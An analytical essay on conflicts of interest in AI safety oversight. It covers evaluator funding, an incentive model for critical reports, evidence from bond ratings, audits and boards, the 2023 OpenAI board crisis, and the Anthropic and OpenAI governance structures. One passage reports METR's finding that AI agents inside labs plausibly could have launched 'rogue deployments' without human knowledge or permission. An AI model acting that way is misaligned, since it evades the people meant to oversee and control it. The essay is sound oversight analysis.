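Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, argues in *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) that evaluators should be paid a fair market price, as in better-established industries. Apart from these fees, Apollo refuses grants and investments from organisations it tests or expects to test, and staff with a financial interest in a company can't work on evaluating that company. As written, the rule on investments would not cover a cloud company that owns part of a lab, unless Apollo also tests the cloud company's models. In January 2026 Apollo announced that it was becoming a public benefit corporation, like Anthropic.

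Apollo has also told job applicants, in *Apollo Research AI safety evals is hiring across evals*, that it decides what it publishes. That can be only partly true of work under contract, since OpenAI reviewed Apollo's report on the o1 model before publication.

The UK AI Security Institute is publicly funded, so it doesn't depend on fees or donors. But it still relies on labs to voluntarily give it access to unreleased models. A government may also want to please a lab, for example to attract a data centre or obtain models for public services. The institute also has a financial tie to another evaluator, METR, which lists it as a funder.

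### Donors with a stake in the labs

An evaluator that takes no money from labs may still depend on donors who own part of one. SaferAI scores labs on their safety practices. According to the newsletter article *Who Funds the Watchdogs*, its main funder is Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, who led Anthropic's first large investment round in 2021. The article also reports that an Anthropic researcher sits on SaferAI's advisory board and comments on its rating method, and that SaferAI publishes no conflict-of-interest policy.

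These claims need some caution because the article contains errors in its figures. It gives $336 million both as one funder's AI safety grants since 2017 and as that funder's grants to all causes since 2011. It also describes a $37.8 billion pledge as about seven times that sum, when it is more than 100 times. Its account of SaferAI's finances may still be right, but it is weaker evidence than a statement from SaferAI or Tallinn would be.

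Other ties appear in the funders' and evaluators' own records. METR's list of supporters includes donors who gave on the recommendation of the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which Tallinn backs. It also includes Schmidt Sciences, the foundation of the former Google chief Eric Schmidt, whom Anthropic named as an investor in the same 2021 round. Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, also invested in that round. His fortune is the main source of money for Coefficient Giving, a grant-making organisation called Open Philanthropy until November 2025.

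Open Philanthropy's *Apollo Research General Support* records a grant of $2,178,700 to Apollo. Epoch AI's *Funders* lists $22.7 million from Coefficient Giving in October 2026 alone. Holden Karnofsky, a founder of Coefficient Giving, joined Anthropic in January 2025 and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei. *Who Funds the Watchdogs* found no evidence that Karnofsky's job influenced any grant.

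A donor who owns part of Anthropic gains if people trust the company, and perhaps also if they distrust OpenAI. SaferAI has consistently ranked Anthropic first, but it has also lowered Anthropic's score from 2.2 to 1.9 and then to about 1.7 out of 5. This record doesn't show whether the ratings are fair, because Anthropic could come first on merit, and a biased rater could still lower its score. A better check would be to have people with no tie to Anthropic apply SaferAI's published criteria to the same labs without knowing which lab was which, although the labs' documents would be hard to anonymize.

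Donors can also favour alarming results. Many of them give to AI safety because they expect advanced AI to be dangerous, and an evaluator that keeps finding little danger may look like a poor use of their money. Philanthropic funding is also unpredictable. The same article reports that revenue at Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies safety methods, fell from $10 million in 2023 to $22,060 in 2024. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* therefore suggests that the labs pay into a common fund.

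### When a critical report pays

A simple inequality describes the evaluator's incentive. A critical report pays only if

B > Δp × V

Here B is what the evaluator gains by publishing the criticism, through a better reputation or lower legal risk. Δp is how much the criticism raises the chance of losing the lab as a client. V is the value of the future fees and access the evaluator would then lose.

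In a hypothetical case, two evaluators each find a serious problem, but only one of them charges fees. The unpaid evaluator values access to the labs more than the paid one does, because its donors support it largely for its inside view of them.

| | Paid evaluator | Unpaid evaluator |
|---|---|---|
| Future fees after costs | $3 million | $0 |
| Value of future access | $1 million | $3 million |
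| V, total at stake | $4 million | $3 million |
| Δp, added chance of losing the lab | 25% | 25% |
| Δp × V, expected loss | $1 million | $750,000 |
| B, benefit of the criticism | $600,000 | $600,000 |

B, the benefit of speaking up, could come mainly from avoiding a scandal. If each evaluator stayed quiet, there might be a 4% chance that the problem would come to light and cost that evaluator $15 million, which makes B 4% × $15 million = $600,000. On these numbers, neither evaluator gains from speaking up. Refusing fees reduces the expected loss from speaking up by a quarter, but the need for access still keeps that loss above B. The paid evaluator would gain only if the chance of exposure rose above 6.7%, and the unpaid one only if it rose above 5%.

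The small number of labs makes the problem worse. An accountant with hundreds of clients can afford to lose one, but only a handful of companies build the most capable models. Suppose the paid evaluator has three other clients, each also worth $4 million, and criticizing one lab raises the chance of losing each of the others by 5 percentage points. The expected loss grows by 3 × 5% × $4 million = $600,000, from $1 million to $1.6 million.

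Different assumptions can reverse the answer. If a critical report also attracted $500,000 in new donations, the unpaid evaluator's benefit would be $1.1 million, so it would gain by publishing and might have a reason to exaggerate. Labs also want evaluators whom outsiders trust, so dropping one after a critical report could harm the lab if the public noticed. Confidential contracts make the public less likely to notice.

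METR's account of its 2026 assessment is the best evidence that the need for access affects a real evaluator. METR writes that its work depends on strong relationships with the companies, and that this affected the design of the assessment and smaller decisions along the way. It let companies leave silently, set a relatively high bar for challenging redactions, and tried not to invite obvious comparisons between companies. It also left out some unflattering claims because they were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant to its main question.

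An evaluator with no ties might also have left out those last claims, since a careful evaluator omits weak and irrelevant points. The silent exit and the tolerance for redactions are stronger evidence, because METR attributes them to its relationships with the companies. METR stands by its conclusions, which were not especially comforting. It found that AI agents inside the labs plausibly could have started small "rogue deployments", groups of agents running without human knowledge or permission, though not ones that could withstand serious countermeasures. Dependence affected how METR worked with the companies and what readers could learn, by METR's own account, but there is no sign that it reversed the overall finding.

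### Bond ratings after the borrower began to pay

Bond ratings provide a clearer test of what happens when the payer changes. Rating agencies grade bonds by how likely the borrower is to repay, and investors once paid for these grades by subscription. Moody's began charging the borrowers, known as issuers, in 1970, and Standard and Poor's (S&P) followed in 1974. For about four years, issuers paid one of the two main agencies while investors paid the other.

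Jiang, Stanford and Xie (2012), in *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?*, compared the two agencies' ratings of the same corporate bonds issued between 1971 and 1978. Before the change, Moody's ratings were higher on average than S&P's. Once S&P started to charge issuers, its ratings rose until they no longer differed from Moody's. The logic of the comparison is

effect of charging issuers = (change in S&P's ratings) − (change in Moody's ratings)

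Both agencies rated the same bonds, so a stronger economy or safer borrowers should have raised both sets of ratings. Subtracting the change at Moody's removes these shared influences. For example, if S&P's average rating rose by half a grade while Moody's stayed the same, the estimated effect would be half a grade.

Jiang, Stanford and Xie also found that S&P gave higher ratings only where its conflict of interest was greater, for bonds that would bring larger fees or whose issuers had weaker credit. That makes innocent explanations less likely, since having more money for research after 1974 or better information from issuers wouldn't obviously lead S&P to raise ratings most where the fees were largest. Still, a higher rating isn't necessarily wrong, and only two agencies were involved, so some other change at S&P could have contributed.

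The evidence from bond ratings is closer to AI evaluation than most of the medical evidence, because a rating, like a safety report, is an expert's opinion about a risk that may not materialise for years. The issuer also chose to seek a rating and benefited from a good one. Bond ratings use a common scale, which makes agencies easier to compare. If two AI evaluators published grades for the same models on a shared scale, and only one later began charging labs, researchers could repeat the bond-rating comparison.

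### Auditors with one large client

Studies of auditors are more reassuring. In *Does Size Matter?*, Reynolds and Francis (2001) looked at individual offices of the five largest accounting firms in the United States. A client that provides a tiny share of a global firm's fees may provide much of one office's, so the local partners have more to lose if it leaves. Reynolds and Francis did not find that offices were more lenient with the clients that mattered most to them. The offices were, if anything, more conservative with large clients, perhaps because a failed audit of a large company brings bigger lawsuits and worse publicity.

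DeFond, Raghunandan and Subramanyam (2002) reached a similar conclusion in *Do Non-Audit Service Fees Impair Auditor Independence?* They studied companies in financial distress, whose auditors had to decide whether to warn that the company might not survive the following year. Auditors who received higher fees were no less likely to give the warning. The researchers suggest that the fear of lawsuits and a damaged reputation outweighed the value of the fees. In the inequality, a large client raises V but can raise B by more.

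That result seems to depend on the surrounding law. *Client Importance, Institutional Improvements, and Audit Quality in China* (Chen, Sun and Wu, 2010) examined individual auditors before and after China strengthened investor protection. Between 1995 and 2000, auditors were less likely to issue a critical opinion on a client that was more important to them. From 2001 the pattern no longer held. The study can't isolate the effect of the reforms because the Chinese economy was changing in other ways at the same time, but the timing fits the idea that auditors resist a valuable client when leniency becomes riskier for them.

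Audit studies are also limited because researchers can see the opinion an auditor published but not the one it should have published, and because large clients differ from small ones in many ways. A single failure, such as Arthur Andersen's leniency towards Enron, would barely change an average across thousands of audits.

AI evaluators currently lack most of the pressures that appear to protect auditors' judgment. American auditors work to detailed legal standards, investors can sue them, and a client's bankruptcy soon shows that a reassuring opinion was wrong. If an AI evaluator misses a danger, nobody may ever discover the mistake, because the harm may not occur or may be impossible to trace to one model. The bond-rating result is therefore probably a better guide to AI evaluation than the American audit studies, at least until evaluators face real penalties for being wrong.

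### The White House accord

The US government has asked the labs to hire outside auditors without changing these incentives much. On September 29, 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI, part of SpaceX, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's name for AI. Amazon and Microsoft, two of the labs' largest partners, were not among the signatories. As Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes it, companies that build frontier models should adopt four layers of control:

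1. internal controls that monitor a model's abilities and behaviour, including risks from hacking and from biological and chemical weapons
2. an internal team that checks whether the controls work
3. an independent external auditor or evaluator that assesses the same thing
4. an independent committee of the board to oversee the findings

The accord creates no legal duties. Trump called it morally binding and said that AI companies should police themselves. In *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Basu (2026) took the same message from the day's events.

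The companies agreed on dates in December, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026). Each company must hire an external auditor, form its internal team and announce a timetable for technical safety controls by December 31, 2026, and must have minimum internal standards for those controls by January 31, 2027. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

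The order of the deadlines could weaken the audits. A company writes the standards that its auditor will apply, and it can hire the auditor a month before it has to settle them. The auditor might then truthfully report that the company's controls met its standards, even though the standards were too low. The auditor could also criticise the standards, but a narrow contract might not require that.

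Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, argues that the accord's main gap is that it does not define independence. The accord does not specify who is qualified to assess a lab or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two labs could keep the same promise with audits of very different quality, and a firm could assess controls it had helped design. Anthropic's evaluation practice with Accenture shows how closely a lab and a possible assessor can work together, although neither company has said that Accenture will audit Anthropic under the accord. Desai wants evaluators to disclose commercial relationships before they start, use defined criteria and submit to independent quality reviews.

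Desai runs Schellman, which sells accredited AI assurance, as the article discloses. Another critic, Patrick Sullivan, works for the audit firm A-LIGN. Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026) presents his case for rules, which is partly that they would protect careful auditors from cheaper, less careful competitors. Both firms could gain business from strict requirements, especially ones that favoured accredited companies over research nonprofits such as METR. This commercial interest is a reason to examine the remedies they propose, but the gap in the accord exists regardless.

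Brundage and colleagues had already proposed some of the missing rules in January 2026: compulsory disclosure of financial relationships, standard contracts that stop labs from shopping for a favourable auditor, and waiting periods for people who move between labs and audit firms. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* also proposes rotating evaluators so that they don't grow too close to a lab. Rotation also reduces the future fees at stake, but each new team would have to learn the lab's systems from the beginning.

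The European Union has begun to define independence for outside evaluators. The European Commission's *Call for participants* (2026) invited experts to a workshop, planned for July, on how independent and qualified these evaluators should be under its code of practice for general-purpose AI. In the United States, each of the six companies can still decide what makes its auditor independent.

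## Boards whose members or companies have business ties

An outside evaluator can report a danger, but only the lab's managers and board can delay the model. The White House accord therefore calls for an independent board committee at each company, but again does not define independence. Researchers have measured how business and social ties affect members of the committees that advise the US drug regulator and directors of large companies. Nobody has done the same for AI labs, whose directors vote in private. The main evidence about AI labs comes from one crisis, at OpenAI in November 2023.

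### Votes on drug advisory committees

Before the FDA decides on a drug, it often asks a committee of outside experts to vote on questions such as whether the drug is safe enough to approve. Members report their financial interests, so researchers can compare those interests with the votes. *Revisiting financial conflicts of interest in FDA advisory committees* (Pham-Kanter, 2014) does this for 1,379 members who cast 15,739 votes at 379 meetings between 1997 and 2011.

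The study reports odds ratios. The odds of a favourable vote are its probability divided by the probability of an unfavourable one, and the odds ratio (OR) compares members who have a tie with members who have none. If members without ties favour the sponsor, the company applying for approval, with probability p₀, then members with a tie do so with probability

p = (OR × p₀) / (1 − p₀ + OR × p₀)

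The last column of the table applies this formula to a hypothetical question on which members without ties split evenly.

| Member's financial ties | Odds ratio | p-value | Chance of a vote for the sponsor |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | | 50% |
| To the sponsor and its competitors | 1.16 | 0.48 | 54% |
| To the sponsor only | 1.49 | 0.03 | 60% |
| Seat on an advisory board, for the sponsor only | 4.97 | 0.005 | 83% |

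An exclusive tie would plausibly matter more, because an expert who consults for five drug companies can more easily risk displeasing one of them, and a vote that pleases the sponsor may displease a competitor. But the evidence for the contrast is weaker than the p-values suggest. I calculated from them that a gap as large as the one between 1.16 and 1.49 would arise by chance roughly a third of the time. The figure for advisory boards is also imprecise, with a 95% interval from about 1.6 to 15.

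The votes also don't show whether the tie or the opinion came first. A company looking for advisers will naturally approach experts who already think well of its drug, and those experts would have voted for it without the money. This explanation is especially plausible for the advisory-board result, because the sponsor picks the board.

Other studies of the same committees found weaker or mixed links between members' ties and their votes. *Conflicts of Interest on Committees of Experts* found a consistent but weak link between ties and votes for approval when it used the FDA's own narrow measure of conflicts. With a broader measure, members with ties were less likely to vote for approval. An earlier study by the campaign group Public Citizen covered 221 meetings between 2001 and 2004. It found only a weak relationship and concluded that excluding the members with conflicts would not have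 changed the outcomes, the trade publication Pink Sheet reported.

Bias in individual members can leave outcomes almost unchanged because one vote seldom decides a question. Suppose a committee has 13 members, close to the average in Pham-Kanter's data, and each votes as if by tossing a coin. One member's vote matters only when the other 12 split six to six, which happens about 23% of the time. Raising that member's chance of a favourable vote from 50% to 60% therefore raises the chance of approval by 0.10 × 23%, or about 2 percentage points. Real members listen to one another, so a persuasive one could have more influence. The effect would also be larger on a smaller board or one where several members share the same tie.

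Rules on financial interests can miss indirect ties. In *Prevalence of ties to industry-funded organizations among patient and consumer representatives*, Kanter and Mankowitz (2026) note that the FDA has paid less attention to committee members who are active in patient groups funded by drug companies. A member of an AI lab's board could have a similar tie through a charity or research institute funded by one of the lab's partners.

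### Directors close to the chief executive

Stock exchanges count directors as independent if they have no financial or family connection to the company or its chief executive. In *It pays to have friends*, Hwang and Kim (2009) also considered social connections. For the large American companies in the Fortune 100 from 1996 to 2005, they recorded whether each director shared the chief executive's university, military service, home region, academic discipline or industry. By the usual definition, 87% of the boards had an independent majority, but 62% did when Hwang and Kim stopped counting socially connected directors as independent.

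At the drug distributor Cardinal Health, 10 of the 13 directors in 2000 were formally independent, but only five were also socially independent. One of the others came from the chief executive's home town, had attended the same university, and had given the chief executive's son a job.

Chief executives earned $3.3 million a year less where a majority of directors were independent both formally and socially. Average pay was $12.8 million. Having a formally independent majority made no significant difference to pay. Boards with social ties to the chief executive were also slower to replace them when the company did badly.

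*External Networking* gives some innocent reasons for such connections. A company may use its chief executive's network to find good directors cheaply, and a chief executive may share bad news more readily with friends. Large, complicated companies might also need both a better-paid chief executive and a more collaborative board, which would produce Hwang and Kim's result without favouritism. But Hwang and Kim also found that the extra pay went with worse performance afterwards. That is hard to explain if the companies were paying for talent, though it does not prove that friendship caused the overpayment.

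Coles, Daniel and Naveen (2014), in *Co-opted Boards*, used a simpler measure that needs no research into anyone's past:

co-option = directors appointed after the chief executive took office / all directors

A chief executive usually has some say in choosing new directors, who may feel loyal in return. Coles and colleagues studied data from 1996 to 2010 on about 1,500 large and medium-sized American companies. On average, 69% of directors were formally independent, but 47% had joined the board under the current chief executive.

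They then compared each company with itself over time. When co-option rose by 32 percentage points, about three seats on a typical board of ten, the link between poor stock returns and the chief executive's dismissal weakened by almost two-thirds. The chief executive's pay rose by 7%, about $345,000 a year, and investment in buildings and equipment rose by 3%. The share of formally independent directors explained little about dismissals or pay. Independent directors who joined under the chief executive monitored no better than other co-opted directors, while those who were on the board before the chief executive took over were stricter.

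Comparing a company with itself over time removes the effect of its permanent traits, but other things may change along with the board. For example, a successful chief executive stays for years, acquires new directors and earns more. Coles and colleagues adjusted for length of service. As a further check, they used a 2002 rule change, when the main US stock exchanges began to require a majority of independent directors. Such a change can increase both independence and co-option. If a board has nine directors who all predate the chief executive, four of them independent, and two independent newcomers replace two insiders, formal independence rises from 44% to 67% and co-option rises from zero to 22%. Results were broadly similar for companies that had to add independent directors under the new rule.

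But other reforms took effect at the same time, and some of the findings are fragile. The investment result disappeared when Coles and colleagues compared companies within an industry instead of comparing each company with itself over time. They also could not observe dismissals, so they counted any chief executive who left before age 60 as dismissed.

Loyal directors may also have advantages. *The bright side of co‐opted boards* links them to more innovation, perhaps because managers take more risks when one failure is less likely to end their careers. A secure chief executive at an AI lab could use that freedom to release a model early, or to delay one and accept the lost revenue. Research on co-option therefore suggests that the chief executive would make this decision, but not which option they would choose.

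### When outsiders know too little

Independent directors may also fail because they don't understand the company. The 2002 rules forced some companies to add outsiders to their boards. In *When are outside directors effective?*, Duchin, Matsusaka and Ozbas (2010) used this change to estimate the effect of adding them. They judged how hard each company was to understand by how many financial analysts followed it, how much the analysts disagreed and how wrong their forecasts were. After outsiders joined the board, performance improved at companies where information was easy to get and got worse where it was hard to get.

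The result is a serious objection to the idea that an independent board is automatically better. AI labs seem to be an extreme case of companies whose information is hard for outsiders to get and interpret. A part-time director usually has to rely on the lab's staff to interpret an ambiguous test result. Directors with relevant expertise often come from companies that sell or buy AI, so excluding everyone with a business tie could leave a board less able to ask good questions.

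But Duchin and colleagues measured financial performance. A board that delayed a dangerous model might look worse by that measure even though it did what a safety advocate would want. Their finding also suggests that, besides changing the directors, a lab could make information easier for them to get by having evaluators report directly to the board.

### Five days at OpenAI

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit and set up a for-profit subsidiary in 2019 to raise money. The nonprofit's board controlled the subsidiary and was, on paper, better protected from commercial pressure than most company boards. Investors could not elect or remove directors, and OpenAI advised them to think of their money "in the spirit of a donation". Microsoft, which had committed about $13 billion, had no board seat. Most directors had to be independent, meaning they held no shares in OpenAI, and only directors without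 a financial stake could vote where investors' interests might conflict with the nonprofit's mission.

By November 2023 OpenAI's board had six members, after three others had left that year. One of the three, the investor Reid Hoffman, had stepped down to avoid conflicts with investments in other AI companies. The insiders on the board were the chief executive, Sam Altman, the chair, Greg Brockman, and the chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever. The outsiders were Adam D'Angelo, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley. D'Angelo held no shares in OpenAI, but he ran Quora, whose Poe service sold access to chatbots from OpenAI and its competitors.

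On Friday, November 17, Sutskever and the three outsiders dismissed Altman as chief executive, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with the board. They also removed Brockman as chair, and he resigned from the company. Microsoft learned of the decision only minutes before the public did. Over the weekend, investors and senior staff pressed the board to reverse it, but late on Sunday the board appointed an outsider, Emmett Shear, as interim chief executive. Within hours, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, announced that Altman and Brockman would lead a new AI research group at Microsoft.

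On Monday most of OpenAI's employees, including Sutskever, signed a letter threatening to follow them unless the board resigned. More than 700 of about 770 employees eventually signed. The letter said that Microsoft had promised jobs for everyone, and Microsoft's technology chief later offered to match their pay. Late on Tuesday, OpenAI announced that Altman would return under a new board, with D'Angelo the only member kept from the old one. Microsoft received a non-voting observer seat, which it gave up in July 2024.

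OpenAI's employees had a lot of money at stake. The investment firm Thrive Capital was about to lead a purchase of their shares that valued the company at $86 billion, roughly three times its value earlier in the year. Employees could expect that price only if the sale went ahead, and OpenAI would have been worth far less after losing its leaders and most of its researchers.

Microsoft was also in a strong position. It supplied OpenAI's computing and had a licence to its technology. Semafor reported at the time that OpenAI had received only a fraction of Microsoft's most recent $10 billion investment, much of it as credit for cloud computing. If OpenAI's staff had accepted Microsoft's offer of jobs, Microsoft could have had the models, the computers and the people who knew how to improve the models.

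That offer changed what the directors could achieve by holding out. According to the employees' letter, the board had told OpenAI's managers that the company's destruction could be consistent with its mission. A nonprofit board might reasonably think so if closing the company would stop dangerous work. But if the staff moved to Microsoft, the work would continue under a board that answered to ordinary shareholders. OpenAI's directors could still legally keep Altman out, but they would have little control over the technology.

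### Other explanations for the reversal

The employees may have acted mainly out of loyalty to Altman or anger at a poorly explained decision. The directors gave few details, even to the managers whose support they needed, and within days they lost the backing of Sutskever and Mira Murati, whom they had first named interim chief executive. A better-prepared board might have kept enough staff to survive. Business Insider later reported that some employees had felt pressure from colleagues to sign and that many did not want to work at Microsoft, so part of the threat may have been a bluff.

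Researchers could in principle test the financial explanation by comparing the equity held by signers and non-signers, but about 91% of employees signed, leaving only about 70 non-signers, and OpenAI has not published individual holdings. Loyalty and financial interest also both favored signing, so an employee could sincerely support Altman and also gain from his return.

Microsoft's motives are equally hard to separate. Its customers used OpenAI's models through its products, and the obvious way to protect those customers was to hire the departing researchers. That could make the board's decision unworkable even if Microsoft had no plan to override it.

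The crisis is weaker evidence about safety judgments. In March 2024 OpenAI summarized a review by the law firm WilmerHale, which concluded that the dismissal followed a breakdown in trust and did not arise from concerns about product safety or the pace of development. In a podcast that May, Toner put more emphasis on safety, saying that Altman had several times given the board inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. She also said that the directors had learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter, which suggests how hard it was for them to get information. The board behind the review owed its position to the settlement, and OpenAI did not publish the full report. But even by Toner's account, the directors were not trying to stop a particular model.

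The episode therefore shows that employees and a partner with no board votes could defeat a formally independent board in five days, but not that they overruled a finding that a model was unsafe. The board also won some concessions. Altman and Brockman did not immediately get their board seats back, and Altman agreed to the review and rejoined the board only when the review ended.

The board's membership fits the pattern that Coles and colleagues found, though one company can't confirm it. Of the four directors who dismissed Altman, all but Toner had joined before he became chief executive in 2019. After the crisis, D'Angelo was the only outside director who had. The new board was also larger and had more business experience.

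### Anthropic's trust and founders

Anthropic divides control between its founders and a trust, which came first. According to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), the trust would initially elect one of five directors, and later three, as time passed or the company raised more money. Two people who work for Wilson Sonsini, a law firm that advised Anthropic on its IPO, co-wrote the article, so it is well informed but not detached. The trust now elects and can remove a majority of the board through a single Class T share, which has no financial value.

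Anthropic's trust has five seats, four of them filled when the company published its prospectus. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, names the trustees as Neil Shah, who runs a global health charity, Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank, the former central banker Ben Bernanke and the physicist Christopher Stubbs. Mowshowitz comments that the trust looks like a body for good corporate governance rather than for AI safety. Existing trustees choose new ones "in consultation with Anthropic", and Anthropic requires trustees to have no financial stake in the company. The consultation gives managers some influence over who supervises them, but much less than if they nominated the trustees themselves.

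Anthropic's prospectus gives the trustees no authority over daily management or strategy, as *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) points out. If the trustees thought a model was unsafe, they could advise against releasing it or replace the directors they had elected, but they could not stop the release themselves. Anthropic must notify the trust before certain important actions. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a pseudonymous post written before the IPO, gives the example of transferring a sufficiently capable model to somebody else.

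A vacancy can remove the trust's majority. In early October 2026, according to loops, the trust was entitled to elect four of Anthropic's seven directors, but one of those seats had been empty since Jay Kreps resigned in May. That left three directors chosen by the trust and three chosen by shareholders, and the chief executive, Dario Amodei, could break a tie unless he had a conflict of interest in the vote. The trust's directors would have needed at least one other director's vote to delay a release that Amodei wanted. The suggestion in loops that Kreps left because of a conflict of interest is a guess.

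The founders' power comes from another special share, Class F, held by a company that belongs to the seven co-founders. The share carries 50.1% of the votes on general matters, including the election of directors the trust does not choose, according to Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). If most of the founders can't agree, its votes follow the public's. The share lapses once the holding company has had fewer than three founders for 90 days.

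Unlike the trustees, the founders have a lot of money at stake. Lichtenberg reports that each owns about 240 million ordinary shares. At the $70 to $78 a share that Anthropic proposed on November 17, each holding was worth $16.8 billion to $18.7 billion. All seven have pledged to give away 80% of their equity, which would leave each with more than $3 billion at those prices. Their joint vote would still be 50.1%, because it doesn't depend on how many shares they own. This control could help them accept a loss for the sake of safety, since outside shareholders can't dismiss them, but those shareholders also can't correct them.

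Anthropic's partners have a large financial interest in the company but almost no votes. Amazon and Google hold Class N shares, which carry votes only where the law requires them. The shares generally become ordinary voting shares if a partner sells them to an unrelated buyer. The voting limit addresses a concern from before the IPO, when *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* warned that a large enough majority of stockholders could change the trust without the trustees' consent, and that Amazon and Google might own much of the stock needed.

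According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic's founders and employees can still overrule the trust if they act together. Anthropic has created Class E shares, which give employees other than the founders a vote on a few matters. OpenAI's staff had to threaten to leave to defeat their board, but Anthropic's staff and founders could do something similar by voting. Anthropic's founders and employees all own shares or stand to gain if the share price rises. However, employees who joined because of the company's mission might use the same power to defend the trust.

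A partner with non-voting shares still has its other sources of power. Microsoft had no vote at OpenAI in 2023 either. If the trust's directors dismissed Anthropic's chief executive, Amazon or Google could offer jobs to the staff. But neither could easily replace Anthropic's other suppliers, so Anthropic's board has more protection than OpenAI's had.

### OpenAI's foundation and safety committee

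In October 2025, OpenAI's nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation, and its business became a public benefit corporation, OpenAI Group. The Foundation appoints all the Group's directors and can remove them. It also received about 26% of the shares, slightly less than Microsoft. The attorneys general of Delaware and California, who oversee charities in their states, negotiated several conditions, including that the Group's directors consider only the mission, and not shareholders' financial interests, on questions of safety and security. That duty is stricter than Anthropic's general obligation to balance its mission with its stockholders' interests, but it would be hard to enforce against directors who sincerely believed that a release was safe.

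The Foundation's safety and security committee can require safeguards and halt a release, even if the model meets OpenAI's own thresholds. Altman was a member when OpenAI set up the committee in May 2024. He left four months later, and Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, became the chair. Kolter sits on the Foundation's board and may observe the Group's meetings, but is not a director of the Group.

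At the time of the restructuring, almost all the other directors served on both boards. The Foundation's directors could replace the Group's directors, but that would mostly have meant replacing themselves. The two boards would therefore be unlikely to disagree, which might help them act quickly but makes the Foundation a weak check on the Group.

The table sets out how control and financial interest differ between the two labs.

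| | Anthropic after its IPO | OpenAI after October 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Who appoints directors? | The trust elects a majority, and the founders' share normally decides the rest | The Foundation appoints all of them |
| Who can remove them? | The trust can remove the directors it elects, but founders and employees may be able to overrule it | The Foundation |
| Who holds equity? | Founders, employees, partners and the public, but not trustees | The Foundation, Microsoft, employees and other investors |
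| Who must stay out? | Anyone with a financial stake, from the trust | The safety committee's chair, from the Group's board |

The OpenAI Foundation benefits when OpenAI's value rises, because its shares pay for its charitable work, whereas Anthropic's trustees gain nothing when their company's value rises. If OpenAI's value doubled, the Foundation could spend far more on medical research, for instance, but it would have to scale back those plans if a delay halved the company's value. This creates a conflict of interest even if no director profits personally. However, an endowment could also make the Foundation more patient than an ordinary investor, because it has no clients waiting to withdraw their money.

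Some directors have business ties of their own. OpenAI's chair, Bret Taylor, co-founded Sierra, which builds customer-service software on models from OpenAI and other labs. Another director, Adebayo Ogunlesi, runs Global Infrastructure Partners, which has joined Microsoft in a fund for data centres. Before Anthropic's IPO, its board included Yasmin Razavi of the investment firm Spark Capital, who held the seat elected by investors, and Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of the drug company Novartis, whom the trust had appointed. These directors understand the technology's customers and costs. Several of their companies would gain from a more capable model, or lose if a model caused a scandal.

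The usual rules on stepping aside don't fit these cases well. Both labs are Delaware companies, and Delaware law deals mainly with transactions in which a director has a personal interest. Taylor's tie would clearly matter if OpenAI wanted to buy Sierra, but a decision to release a model isn't a contract with Sierra, even though Sierra might use the model the next day. A rule for safety decisions would have to cover directors whose companies buy from, supply or invest in the lab. Covering every such tie might leave too few informed directors to vote, the problem Duchin and colleagues identified. Pham-Kanter's results would support a narrower rule that excluded only directors with a strong tie to one interested company, but the evidence for that distinction is uncertain.

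OpenAI's safety committee has the clearest formal power over a release at either lab, but outsiders don't know whether it has ever used that power. In November 2025, Kolter declined to tell the Associated Press whether the committee had stopped or changed a release, citing the confidentiality of its work. A yearly count of the models it reviewed, delayed and approved with conditions would let outsiders see whether the committee ever disagreed with management, without revealing dangerous details.

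## Release decisions and limits on use when a partner has a stake

Boards and managers make safety decisions in private, so outsiders usually learn how money affected a decision only when an accident or dispute makes documents public. In the best-documented example, Boeing promised to pay an airline if the airline's pilots could not move easily to a new aircraft. Nobody has published an AI contract with a similar term, but AI labs are known to have made several decisions about releases, testing and permitted uses while a partner or customer had money at stake.

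### Boeing's promise to Southwest Airlines

In December 2011 Boeing agreed to pay Southwest Airlines $1 million for each 737 MAX it delivered if Southwest's pilots could not fly the new model and the older 737 NG interchangeably. *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) describes the terms. Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure wrote the report after an 18-month investigation. Boeing would owe the payment if the pilots could not switch between models "due to any reason", including reasons unrelated to training. Boeing also promised to cover Southwest's direct training costs beyond 10 hours if the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aviation regulator, required longer training or sessions in a flight simulator.

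The committee put Boeing's exposure at nearly $400 million. That figure seems to assume $1 million for each of 395 aircraft, made up of the 34 Southwest already had, 246 firm orders and 115 options. Southwest might never have used the options, and without them the exposure would have been $280 million, plus any training costs.

Boeing's documents show that it worked hard to avoid simulator training. The chief engineer of the MAX programme told the committee that this was a "design objective". In 2013 Boeing staff discussed MCAS, new software that could push the aircraft's nose down without a command from the pilot. According to a summary of their meeting, presenting MCAS as a new function might increase the certification and training requirements. Boeing did not tell the FAA that in 2012 one of its test pilots had taken more than 10 seconds to respond when MCAS activated in a simulator, and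 had called the result catastrophic.

In 2015, FAA staff in Seattle thought six other systems on the MAX might require more training, and that some would probably require a simulator. The FAA eventually approved a computer course that it expected to take about two hours. MCAS later played a key role in two crashes that killed 346 people. In January 2020, Boeing reversed its position and recommended simulator training for all MAX pilots.

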